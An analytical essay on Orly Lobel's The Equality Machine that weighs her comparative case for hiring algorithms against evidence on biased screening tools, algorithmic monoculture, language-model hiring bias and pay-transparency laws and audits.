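# Orly Lobel on algorithmic hiring, pay equity and workplace AI in The Equality Machine

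## Lobel's argument: compare the algorithm with the human decision-maker

Orly Lobel is a professor of law at the University of San Diego, where she directs the Center for Employment and Labor Policy. She teaches employment law, consults for governments and companies, and has served as an expert witness on discrimination. Her earlier books include *Talent Wants to Be Free* and *You Don't Own Me*, and much of her research concerns competition in markets. *The Equality Machine*, published in 2022, covers hiring, pay, medicine, media, dating and care robots. Lobel argues that digital technology can reduce discrimination if people design it and check it for that purpose. She wrote the book partly in response to well-known books of the preceding years, such as *Weapons of Math Destruction* and *Automating Inequality*, that focused on the harm algorithms do.

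### The basic terms

A hiring algorithm is software that finds, scores, ranks or rejects job applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vendor, pymetrics, built such tools. Applicants play short online games that measure traits like risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics took game results from at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role and fitted a model to distinguish them from random profiles in its own database.

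The model learns its scoring rule from those past examples, which are called the training data. The outcome it learns to predict is called the target. Here the target is effectively whether an applicant resembles the people now in the job, rather than whether the applicant would do it well. If an employer hired its current staff through a biased process, the model learns that bias. OnLabor, a labor-law blog, makes the same point about machine learning in general, saying that a system that learns from biased decisions will forecast with the same bias.

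A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids employers to discriminate. Even if the trait is deleted from the data, other features can act as proxies, which reveal it indirectly. Examples include a first name like Jamal or softball listed as a hobby on a résumé.

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient job-related justification. Learned models mostly raise concerns about disparate impact, because it can happen without anyone intending it. Regulators look for it with a rule of thumb, under which there is adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant.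 Such a finding can start an investigation but does not by itself make the practice illegal.

### The argument step by step

Lobel starts with human decision-making, which she describes in the book as "inherently limited, flawed, and biased", and which is also hard to inspect. In a *Notice & Comment* post, Talia Gillis quotes her reply to the complaint that algorithms are black boxes: "what about the black box of the human mind?" Gillis gives the example of a mortgage broker who charges one borrower more than another. The broker may expect a default, know that the borrower has nowhere else to go, or be prejudiced, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

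Software decisions, by contrast, leave what Lobel calls a "digital paper trail" in Future Hindsight's *AI for Equality* (2022), a podcast interview. Auditors can review the outputs, and a flaw they find can be corrected. The correction then carries over to later decisions in a way that a talk with a manager may not. Lobel therefore concludes that a tool should be judged against the process it would replace, which is her standard of comparative advantage. In the book, she writes that we need only be convinced of technology's "potential and ability to do better than our current systems".

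Lobel's comparison contains two tests, which she states together in the interview: "who fares better and what has a better improvement trajectory". In *Reply to the Dream Team*, her answer to a 2023 symposium on the book, she calls this a "dynamic comparative lens", which also considers how easily people can detect the flaws in each system and how far each can improve. This makes the standard much easier to meet, because a tool that does worse than managers today could pass on its prospects. An applicant it rejects today gets no benefit from next year's version. The argument therefore depends heavily on someone auditing and repairing the tools. Lobel accepts this, and says that AI will not close gaps without policy and willing companies.

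Two legal scholars in the symposium agree with Lobel that human judgment is opaque. In *Discrimination and the Human Algorithm*, Lemley points out that judges always know a defendant's sex when passing sentence, yet do not mention it when they explain a longer term for a man. "AIs have to show their work", Lemley writes, and suspects that much of the backlash against them arises because we can see their discrimination, rather than because they discriminate more than people do. In *Can We Build an Equality Machine?*, Arnow-Richman calls the human mind the ultimate "black box". She sees a racist or sexist output in a trial run as an opportunity for reform, because it exposes bias that people take for granted in ordinary working life. She adds that reform takes money, legislation, independent oversight and a lot of human work.

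Lemley's slogan goes a bit too far, because a machine-learning model's output does not include reasons, and how the model combines features can be very hard to follow. But researchers can run the model repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere, a test that nobody could do with the hiring managers at 156 companies.

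The same study also shows that a flaw can go unnoticed even when the records exist. Researchers from pymetrics had already analyzed the company's results with all jobs pooled and found no disparity that would call for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues agree about the pooled figures, in which the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.9. But US guidelines apply job by job, and when Bommasani and colleagues split the data that way, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before use. The records already existed, but it took outsiders, with access that the vendor chose to grant, to analyze them by position.

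### Fallacies about automation

In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), an article for the Florida Law Review, Lobel uses the comparative standard to critique policy. She lists six fallacies in the debate on automation and traces many to the failure to compare. Four of the six matter most for employment.

Lobel first argues that critics apply a double standard, demanding perfection of machines but not of people. Her example is the self-driving car, which she says should be compared with human drivers, not with a world free of crashes. The same principle applies to hiring, but the comparison is harder to measure because hardly anyone counts the good applicants a recruiter passed over, whereas police and insurers do count crashes.

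She also objects to treating AI as fixed, as when people take one failed system as proof that the technology fails. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which the company never deployed, is the case she returns to most. Machine-learning systems change as their makers test them and add data, so an old failure may say little about a current product. (It also follows that an old success may say little, a point she does not press.)

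Another fallacy is to give more weight to the risks of using a tool than to the risks of not using it. Lobel connects this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. She notes that the draft EU AI Act addressed the dangers of using AI but not the dangers of keeping a worse system. She finds some legal support for the opposite view in Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Supreme Court has read it as requiring the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". Lobel reasons that if employers now have much better ways to find such barriers, they arguably have to use them. This is a bold reading, because the cases behind the phrase concerned requirements that employers had imposed, such as diplomas and minimum heights, and the Court did not tell employers to adopt a new selection method.

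Finally, she argues that adopting a technology and banning it are not the only options. Lawmakers can regulate data, punish misuse and pay for testing. An employer could use software to widen the pool of candidates without letting it reject anyone.

Her other two points are that critics ignore scarcity and that they assume the harm always falls hardest on the vulnerable. The point about scarcity has some force in hiring. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, more than Bommasani and colleagues think people could feasibly review by hand. At that volume, the realistic alternative to a screening tool is a hurried skim or an arbitrary cut-off, and even a tool that isn't very good might do better.

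These points rebut some bad arguments that a hiring algorithm can't beat a manager, but they don't show that any particular algorithm does. Lobel wants policymakers to evaluate that.

### Class and complacency

In *Dreams and Dystopia*, also from the symposium, Bodie describes *The Equality Machine* as two books in one, an optimistic book and a darker catalog of so many abuses that the optimism is hard to sustain. Bodie's main complaint is that Lobel's idea of equality concentrates on differences of race, sex and sexual orientation, "leaving class-based economic inequality somewhat in the shadows". The example is Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace that Lobel advises on policy. She discusses its gender earnings gap but does not object to the platform's classing its workers as contractors, which excludes them from most US employment law. Bodie adds that data reflects culture, so technical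 fixes alone cannot overcome inequality.

Lobel replies that she sets out her values in the book, including a commitment to global justice and a social democratic kind of liberalism, and that she deliberately leaves some choices to democratic debate. She also points to her criticism, in the Florida article, of an American civil rights tradition that neglects socioeconomic welfare. This fairly answers the suggestion that she does not care about class, but it does not address the case of Fiverr. A platform could pay men and women contractors equally, and so improve on the biased clients it replaces, while leaving all of them without the protections employees have. Whoever judges comparative advantage chooses what to measure, and if they measure only the gap between groups, they overlook how well or badly everyone is treated.

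Tomer Kenneth and Oren Tamir largely agree with Lobel about method. Their post, *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A "Mature Position" About AI*, borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's phrase for an outlook alert to the risks of both action and inaction. But they question whether she always keeps to it, and call the passages where they think she lapses "moments of complacency". Lobel reports that care robots help elderly patients and relieve their caregivers. Kenneth and Tamir answer that giving care may itself build empathy and social ties, and that a society quick to adopt robots may miss the chance to rethink how it organizes care. They also defend Timnit Gebru, the AI researcher who lost her job at Google after a dispute over an article on the risks of large language models, and who argued for outside pressure on companies. Lobel prefers to steer companies from within as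 well, but Kenneth and Tamir think tough outside criticism may be what makes the inside efforts happen.

Lobel concedes that overreliance on technology could breed complacency. But she has long rejected the idea that critics must stay outside to avoid being co-opted, and she warns that if thoughtful people opt out, a small group will go on shaping the technology without them. This answers the point about Gebru better than the point about care. The worry about care is that comparing the robot with today's overworked nurse leaves out a third option, changing the nurse's job. Similarly, a firm can improve the way its managers choose whom to hire. In her article, Lobel writes of comparing automation with "competing options", in the plural, so her standard can include such alternatives if someone proposes them.

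### One vendor, many employers

A prejudiced manager can shut an applicant out of one company, but a vendor's software may screen applicants for a hundred. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and the pymetrics study provides the first observations of its effects on real applicants across employers. The data covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

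Bommasani and colleagues looked for systemic rejection, meaning that the tools recommended a person for none of the positions he or she applied to. It happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and to 4% of those who applied to ten. The figure for ten is high. If ten employers each independently turned down half their applicants, about one applicant in a thousand would be rejected by all ten. The researchers' baseline uses the actual rejection rate of each position, and the observed rates of systemic rejection were above it at every number of applications.

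The decisions were not independent, because applicants could take the games only once in 330 days and pymetrics reused the results for every application in between. Some companies also shared a model. Every applicant in the simulated sample got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

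Employers might all turn down the same person because that person is a weak candidate, rather than because they share a vendor. The researchers had no separate measure of quality, so they compare their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections across companies looked independent. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because Kline and colleagues had made their applicants about equally appealing, which left employers few differences in merit to agree on. Real applicants do differ in merit, and this may explain some of the excess in the pymetrics data.

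Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. Suppose firms hire one after another, all using the same algorithm to rank candidates. The first firm takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work as when each firm uses its own ranking. Whether a particular social group fares worse depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan also make a point close to Lobel's, that bias may be easier to find and remove with a single algorithm because the outcomes trace back to one ranking.

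This is convincing about the total but less comforting about the individual who keeps being turned away. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would respond as candidates gain credentials and experience, so the same people wouldn't have to lose every year. Yet pymetrics kept an applicant's game results unchanged for most of a year, long enough to cover many job searches.

They take an objection about information more seriously. Because separate judges make different mistakes, together they can know more than one good judge. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each do better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does, but the people they hire can be worse on average than if both had kept their own methods. Combining many algorithms into one could restore the lost accuracy, if it is practical, but applicants would still face the same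 verdict everywhere.

That model matters for Lobel's standard because a tool can outperform each employer's own managers and still leave the market as a whole worse off. The comparison therefore has to be between one shared tool and many separate decision-makers, and it has to count the fresh look a rejected applicant would get from another employer among the things the tool replaces. Lobel's reasoning allows for this, and in her reply to the symposium she names industries dominated by a few firms as a particular challenge to building equality machines. The evidence on human decision-makers is limited. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions, not far from the 10.6% with adverse impact at pymetrics, but the two studies measured different things, and some of Kline's companies probably used algorithms themselves. Nobody knows how often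 recruiters at the 156 employers in the pymetrics study would have rejected the same people.

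## Hiring algorithms: Amazon's abandoned tool and how bias is corrected

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known failure in automated hiring, and nearly everything the public knows about it comes from one Reuters story. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built software to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men.

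The models tracked some 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, and favored verbs like "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. They marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. By 2015 Amazon had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Its engineers made the models neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

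Besides being biased, Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the end its results were almost random. The case is therefore weak evidence of how women would fare under a tool that worked.

Lobel reads the episode as a success for testing, in which Amazon checked for bias, found it and never deployed the tool. She is right that the testing found bias. Engineers located a penalty on a single word, which nobody could do with a recruiter's private reactions. But "never deployed" is too strong. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires, without relying solely on them. Amazon did not dispute that they looked. Both statements could be true if "evaluate" means a formal assessment, but a recruiter who starts with the names at the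 top of a list has already let the list affect who gets a job.

Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, found the bias unsurprising given how many of the company's engineers were men. She also told Reuters that suing over such tools could be very hard, because candidates might never know an employer had used one. The public learned of Amazon's records only because insiders talked to a reporter.

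### Why deleting sex does not delete the bias

An invented example shows how a proxy works. A firm gets applications from 800 men and 200 women, all equally skilled. Its managers hire 160 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%). Half the women, including 10 of the 20 hired, have the word "women's" on their résumés. The firm then removes sex from the data and trains a model to predict whom it would hire.

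Of the 100 résumés with the word, 10 led to a job, so the model gives each a 10% chance of a job. The other 900, from 800 men and 100 women, led to 170 jobs, so it gives each of those 18.9%. Every man therefore scores 18.9%, while women average 14.4%. The word has nothing to do with skill, but the model reproduces part of the managers' bias by using it.

Women's average score is still higher than the 10% rate at which managers hired them, because the model can't tell half of them from men. A penalty on the word "women's" therefore doesn't prove that women do worse under the software than under the people it replaces. Cowgill (2020) makes the general point in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that an algorithm can put a negative weight on a trait and still help people who have it, if recruiters penalized the trait even more. Nobody has published that comparison for Amazon.

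But employers usually rank people by score. If the firm fills 180 jobs from the top and picks at random among ties, all 180 hires come from the 900 résumés without the word. On average, they will be 160 men and 20 women, the same as before. The women with the word on their résumés now have no chance of being hired, whereas the managers hired one in ten of them. Someone who compared only the total numbers of men and women hired would miss this change.

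### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is to mask identity. This keeps a recruiter from reacting to a name or photograph, but a model can still use proxies, as the example shows. Some proxies are also useful predictors. *Help Wanted*, Rieke and Bogen's 2018 report for the research group Upturn, describes an employer that wanted workers to stay longer and found that the best predictor was how far they lived from work, which also correlated strongly with race. Deleting that variable would have made the predictions less accurate, but keeping it risked excluding people by race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language models showed demographic bias in response to even subtle sociocultural markers in anonymized résumés.

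Another approach is to change the target. In *The Machine in the Mirror*, another essay from the symposium on Lobel's book, Bornstein points to Lobel's example of Blendoor, a recruiting platform that trained its algorithm on performance measures instead of the résumés of past hires. Blendoor reported that its clients hired more women and members of racial minorities, but the company is the only source for that result. In the invented example, the change would help if the firm rated its staff fairly, because the women it hired would do as well as the men and the word would lose its penalty. If managers rate women lower for the same work, the penalty comes back. Rieke and Bogen mention a résumé-screening company whose model treated being named Jared and playing high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. A firm also has performance data only for the people it hired, who in the example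 include just ten women with the word on their résumés.

Game-based tests, such as those from pymetrics and Knack, don't use résumés, so a model can't penalize the word "women's" on them. This is why they appeal to Lobel. But groups can also differ in their game scores, and a scoring rule modeled on current staff can still favor applicants who resemble those staff. The adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics is better evidence than either vendor's claims.

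Textio's software is used earlier in the process, to suggest changes to the wording of job advertisements so that they appeal to a wider range of people. If new wording doubled the number of women who apply to the invented firm, from 200 to 400, and the managers still hired 10% of them, the firm would hire 40 women instead of 20, but each woman would still be half as likely as a man to be hired. Wording also can't help people who never see the advertisement, and Rieke and Bogen point out that automated systems increasingly determine who does. Any gains that Textio reports for its customers are again the vendor's own figures.

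Lobel most emphasizes using protected characteristics to check or steer an algorithm's results. Bornstein quotes her describing a growing consensus among computer scientists that "it is better to direct an algorithm's outputs than to restrict its inputs". If the invented firm records sex, it can see the gap between 14.4% and 18.9%, trace it to one word and remove that word from the model. Everyone then scores 18%, unless another proxy remains.

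The firm could instead leave the model unchanged and select men and women at equal rates, where the law allows it, which would mean 144 men and 36 women. But within each sex the firm would still be using the faulty ranking, so all 36 women would come from the half without the word. Equal rates can also lower the quality of hires if the groups differ in relevant qualifications. Removing the bad feature is better, when someone can find it.

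### Recruiters and algorithms before language models

Two studies compared older résumé-screening software with recruiters. Cowgill ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. The company made no special effort to remove bias, though such models generally leave out names and demographic data.

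The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved roughly 800, those with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the approved group anyway, and the automatic interviews added another 30%, people the model approved but recruiters rejected.

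Those extra candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted. They included more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. These results are strong evidence for Lobel's argument, but they cover one job at one company and come from a working draft that is missing some comparison figures.

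Cowgill argues that even a model trained on biased decisions can do this because recruiters are inconsistent. They sometimes interview someone they would normally reject, and the model learns from the result. Another hypothetical example shows when this inconsistency is enough. A recruiter repeatedly chooses between candidates who pass interviews 60% of the time and candidates who pass 30% of the time, and is biased toward the weaker group.

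- If the recruiter picks the stronger kind 20% of the time, it earns offers in 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.6) and the weaker kind in 24% (0.8 × 0.3). A model trained on offers prefers the weaker kind and chooses it every time, which is worse than the recruiter.
- If the recruiter picks the stronger kind 40% of the time, the figures are 24% and 18%, and the model chooses the stronger kind every time.

The model switches to preferring the stronger kind of candidate when the recruiter picks that kind a third of the time. If the two kinds are equally good, the model keeps preferring the recruiter's favorite unless the recruiter picks at random. So this mechanism helps overlooked candidates who are clearly better than the favored ones, but not those who are just as good, like the women in the earlier example.

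The experiment also tested how seeing a recommendation affects recruiters. Excluding applicants who withdrew, recruiters who judged independently agreed with 60% of the model's approvals, while those who had been told that the model approved of the candidate agreed with 85%. This makes it more likely that the recommendations Amazon's recruiters looked at also influenced their decisions.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares a Fortune 500 firm's recruiters with two algorithms, using 88,666 applications made between 2016 and early 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The first algorithm is a standard model that picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. It exploits past patterns, so it favors the kinds of people who have done well at the firm before.

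The second algorithm also explores. It ranks applicants by their predicted chance of success plus an allowance for the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%, one based on 1,000 similar people and the other on 20. With an allowance of two standard errors, the first scores about 12% and the second about 23%, so the second gets the interview. The firm adds the result to the training data, and the allowance shrinks as it sees more applicants similar to the second.

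| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewed applicants hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did. The exploring model still raised the shares of Black, Hispanic and female candidates when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from it, presumably because other information still revealed unusual backgrounds.

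This was a reconstruction from old records, and no applicant got an interview because of it. The firm rejected 95% of applicants at the first review, and nobody knows how they would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates from interviewed applicants with similar records, which is reliable if recruiters had no useful information that the data lacked. That is plausible, since recruiters saw only what applicants submitted online. The study also defined success as passing the firm's interviews and accepting its offer, so any bias among the interviewers would affect its measure of quality. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired.

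The table supports Lobel and her critics about equally. An algorithm designed to explore selected a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did, and had a higher hiring rate, without a quota. The standard kind cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half while more than tripling the hiring rate, so an employer that looked only at efficiency would have considered it a success. Li and colleagues believed that most commercial tools were the standard kind, and found no firm using the exploring kind.

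### Language models

An employer can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model that has never seen the company's hiring records. This avoids Amazon's mistake, but the model still has biases from its own training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after the stage that trains them to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Demographic details had small effects before that stage and far larger ones afterward, when the models favored women and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. Lobel is right that designers can change how a model treats a group, but this change helped some groups and hurt another, and employers who buy the model had no part in choosing it.

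In *Once Upon a Team* (2026), language models picked software teams and assigned the tasks, and demographic cues affected how they valued technical credentials. An audit that counted only who joined the team would miss bias in who got the leading roles.

Changing vendors may not help much. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) varied the demographic traits on otherwise identical profiles and compared callback rates across models from ten providers. The models shared biases, and the rate of systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the group. The concern about employers relying on a single vendor therefore also applies to employers that use different ones.

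Audits like these can show that a model is biased, but applying Lobel's standard also requires a measure of the recruiter's bias. The same requirement applies to software that conducts or scores interviews. In 2018 HireVue was already analyzing speech and facial expressions in video interviews. Its chief executive told Dastin that clients were looking beyond Ivy League schools as a result, but this was a vendor's claim with no comparison group.

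In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had earlier run with people, so the models' results can be compared with human ones. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the player learns at once whether the hire worked out. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but players don't know that.

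People tend to repeat what worked. If a Tufa does well as a doctor, they hire more Tufa doctors, and end up believing that the groups differ. An index of how strongly hiring sorts the groups into different jobs runs from 0, when each group is spread evenly over four classes of job, to 2, when each group is confined to one class. Random hiring gives 0.25, because 40 hires never come out perfectly even. Human players scored 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Which group got which jobs changed from run to run, so the models were mostly forming new stereotypes during the game instead of repeating old ones.

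This result counts more against Lobel than any other here. The models did worse than people at the same task, and newer and larger models did worse than their predecessors, although she expects machines to improve more than people. The remedy fits her argument better. Wu and colleagues added a bonus for variety, worth a full point for the first hire from a group into a class of jobs, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. Nearly all the models then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus. Asking the models to be fair worked much less well. Like the uncertainty allowance in the exploring algorithm, the bonus shrinks as hires accumulate and rewards the model for choosing someone unfamiliar.

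The game exaggerates the problem in some ways. With a 90% success rate everywhere, a player loses nothing by repeating earlier choices, and the only information the models had about an applicant was the group. In a similar task about resettling refugees, most models came close to random assignment once they also had each person's age and education, though Claude and Gemini models remained more stratified. The models tested are also old. But since stratification rose with each generation the researchers compared, it would be rash to assume that later models stratify less, especially if an employer gives a hiring agent access to the results of its past choices.

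## Pay and promotion: transparency laws and software that finds gaps

A company that hires men and women at equal rates can still pay them differently, and the women may never find out. In *Knowledge Pays*, a 2020 article in the Columbia Law Review, Lobel argues that the gender pay gap has outlasted the Equal Pay Act of 1963 in large part because employers know what everyone earns and workers mostly don't. Lilly Ledbetter found out that she earned less than men doing the same work when one of them secretly told her his salary, as Cullen (2023) recounts in *Is Pay Transparency Good?*, a review of the research. Her lawsuit led to a 2009 federal law on pay claims.

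### Changing who knows what

Lobel describes a wave of state laws that give workers more information about pay. Employers may not punish people for discussing pay with colleagues, and in some states they must show applicants the pay scale on request. Someone who learns that she is underpaid can ask for a raise, look for another job or sue. Federal law has long protected workers who discuss pay, but many employers demand secrecy anyway, so Lobel proposes requiring employment contracts to mention this right.

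The laws also limit what employers can find out about applicants' past pay. According to *The New Massachusetts Equal Pay Law* (Kimball, 2023), Massachusetts was the first state to stop employers asking about it, in a law that took effect in July 2018. In *Hitting the Books* (2022), an extract from *The Equality Machine*, Lobel explains that an employer who bases an offer on someone's last salary copies any discrimination in it, and that the gap is likely to grow with each move. If a woman on $60,000 and a man on $66,000 both move for 10% more, the gap grows from $6,000 to $6,600, but she still earns 9% less than he does. The percentage gap would widen only if her percentage raise were smaller than his.

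Pay gaps may arise in negotiation. Women tend to ask for less, which Lobel calls the negotiation deficit, and people tend to think worse of them when they do ask, which she calls the negotiation penalty. In one study she cites, 93% of female MBA students at Carnegie Mellon University accepted the first salary offered, compared with 43% of the men. The economists Andreas Leibbrandt and John List found that women were as willing as men to negotiate when the employer said that pay was negotiable. Lobel therefore wants employers to show applicants the pay scale without learning their previous salaries.

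Employers also have to explain more of the differences in what they pay. A law that requires equal pay only for "equal work" lets an employer justify unequal pay by pointing to small differences in duties. California, Massachusetts, New York and other states now apply their laws to jobs that are "comparable" or "substantially similar", and expect the employer to give a reason for any difference in pay. New Jersey's guidance allows comparisons between lawyers who review contracts and lawyers who litigate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Critical Steps for Employers to Legally Close the Wage Gap*. Federal courts disagree about whether a previous salary counts as a reason. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2018 that it does not, and again in 2020 after the Supreme Court sent the case back.

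Lobel thinks lawsuits alone can't close pay gaps, because someone has to know enough to sue and a judgment comes years after the underpayment began. She prefers what she calls a governance approach, in which companies check their own pay continuously and the law rewards them for fixing what they find. Massachusetts gives a legal defense to an employer that has evaluated its pay and can show reasonable progress on gender gaps. Colorado became the third state with some protection of this kind in 2021, according to *The State of Pay Equity Laws in the US* (2021) by Syndio, a company that sells pay audit software. Lobel expects regular reporting and published pay scales to achieve more than rules about hiring, since gaps can open at any stage of a career.

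The obvious weakness is that the employer designs the audit that protects it. A great deal then depends on what the audit measures.

### What a pay audit measures

In the book, Lobel pairs these legal reforms with technology. Her example for workers in the Future Hindsight interview is Know Your Worth, an app that gathers the salaries people share online so that others can compare their own. For employers, Syndio sells a pay audit product called PayEQ and an AI tool that recommends what to pay people. A company with such software can audit its pay after every round of raises instead of waiting for a complaint.

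Lobel told Future Hindsight that even well-meaning employers need the software, because people are bad at understanding their own pay decisions and because job titles can hide pay gaps. She also sits on the board of the Pay Equity Alliance with leaders from companies such as Nordstrom and NerdWallet.

Lobel warns that a program can learn that certain kinds of employees are usually underpaid and reflect that in its salary offers. She also hopes that bots will one day negotiate on people's behalf and avoid the negotiation penalty. The studies she cites are stronger evidence that bots can negotiate well than that they would raise women's pay.

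Auditors usually estimate pay gaps by regression, which compares men and women who are alike in other recorded respects. A simple version is:

ln(wᵢ) = α + βFᵢ + γSᵢ + εᵢ

For employee i, wᵢ is annual pay and ln is the natural logarithm, which puts pay differences in percentage terms. Fᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and Sᵢ is 1 for a senior employee and 0 for a junior one. α is the logarithm of a junior man's typical pay, β is the difference in log pay associated with being a woman, γ is the difference associated with being senior, and εᵢ is the part of log pay that these terms don't account for. The software picks the values of α, β and γ that minimize the sum of the squared εᵢ. The adjusted pay gap is 1 − e^β, where e is about 2.718. A real audit would add terms for things like experience and location.

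Take an invented company with 100 men and 100 women.

| Grade | Men | Men's pay | Women | Women's pay | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior | 50 | $120,000 | 25 | $117,000 | 2.5% |
| Junior | 50 | $80,000 | 75 | $78,000 | 2.5% |
| Everyone (average pay) | 100 | $100,000 | 100 | $87,750 | 12.25% |

The regression gives a β of about −0.025, which is an adjusted gap of 2.5%. The company can close it by giving each senior woman $3,000 more and each junior woman $2,000 more, which costs $225,000 a year. The software will then show no gap. But women's average pay will be $90,000, still 10% below the men's, because half the men are senior and only a quarter of the women are.

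Whether that is discrimination depends on how people became senior. If most of the women joined recently, it may not be. If managers pass over women for promotion, then controlling for grade hides the discrimination, because the discrimination affects which grade women reach. Dropping grade from the model isn't a good answer either, since the audit would then compare people who do quite different jobs.

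The company needs to check promotions separately. Suppose that in one year it promotes 10 of its 50 junior men and 6 of its 75 junior women, which is 20% against 8%. A pay audit that controls for grade would miss this difference, but comparing promotion rates would reveal it. The company would then have to ask whether the men and women were equally ready for promotion, and if it relies on performance ratings to decide, biased ratings could hide the problem again. Previous salary is just as bad a control, because it makes a gap inherited from another employer look justified.

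Lobel says little about promotion. *Knowledge Pays* lists it among the stages at which disparities hold women back, and praises Maryland for prohibiting "mommy tracks", jobs that employers tailor in ways that limit women's careers. The book extract adds that women ask for promotions less often than men, and that employers often set the raise as a percentage of current salary. Her limited treatment of promotion is a significant gap, because Bornstein attributes much of the gender and racial pay gaps to the industries people work in and how senior they are, and software that compares people within a grade can't do much about either.

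### Narrower gaps and higher pay

A gender pay gap can narrow because women earn more or because men earn less. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021) studied state laws that protect workers who discuss pay, which 18 states and the District of Columbia had passed since 2004. They tracked private-sector wages before and after each law in a large Census Bureau survey covering 2000 to 2016. Wages fell by 2.2% in the year after a law passed and were down 2.7% by the third year.

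Their explanation is that openness can make a raise more expensive for the employer. Say ten people do the same job for $80,000 and one asks for $5,000 more. If pay is secret, agreeing costs the employer $5,000. If everyone will hear about it, agreeing may cost $50,000, because the other nine may want the same raise. So the employer refuses, and the worker has good reason to believe the refusal is final. Pay becomes more equal, but the employer has more power to set the pay level.

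On this theory, transparency should affect people less if they don't bargain individually. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson found that wages fell by 3.2% among workers with four-year degrees, with negligible declines among workers without degrees and in more unionized occupations. But their estimate for workers without degrees is imprecise enough to allow a fall of up to 2.7%, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. They also found a 0.5% rise in employment, and calculated that new workers entering at low pay could account for less than a third of the fall in wages.

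They then looked at nine studies from five countries, and in six of the studies men's wages fell more than women's. This narrows the gap without making women better off. If a man earning $100,000 a year loses 3% and a woman earning $90,000 loses 1%, the gap shrinks from 10% to 8.1%, but she earns $900 a year less. Anyone applying Lobel's comparative standard to these laws has to decide whether this result counts as doing better.

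Cullen's review suggests that the answer depends on whose pay people get to see.

| What people can see | Where | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleagues' pay, if they choose to discuss it | US states | Wages fell 2.2% in the first year |
| Average pay in the firm, by sex and occupation | Denmark | Wages fell 2.8%, compared with firms just too small for the law to cover |
| Expected pay in every job advertisement | Slovakia | People hired after the law earned 3% more than those hired before |
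| Pay range in job advertisements | Colorado | Advertised salaries rose about 3% |
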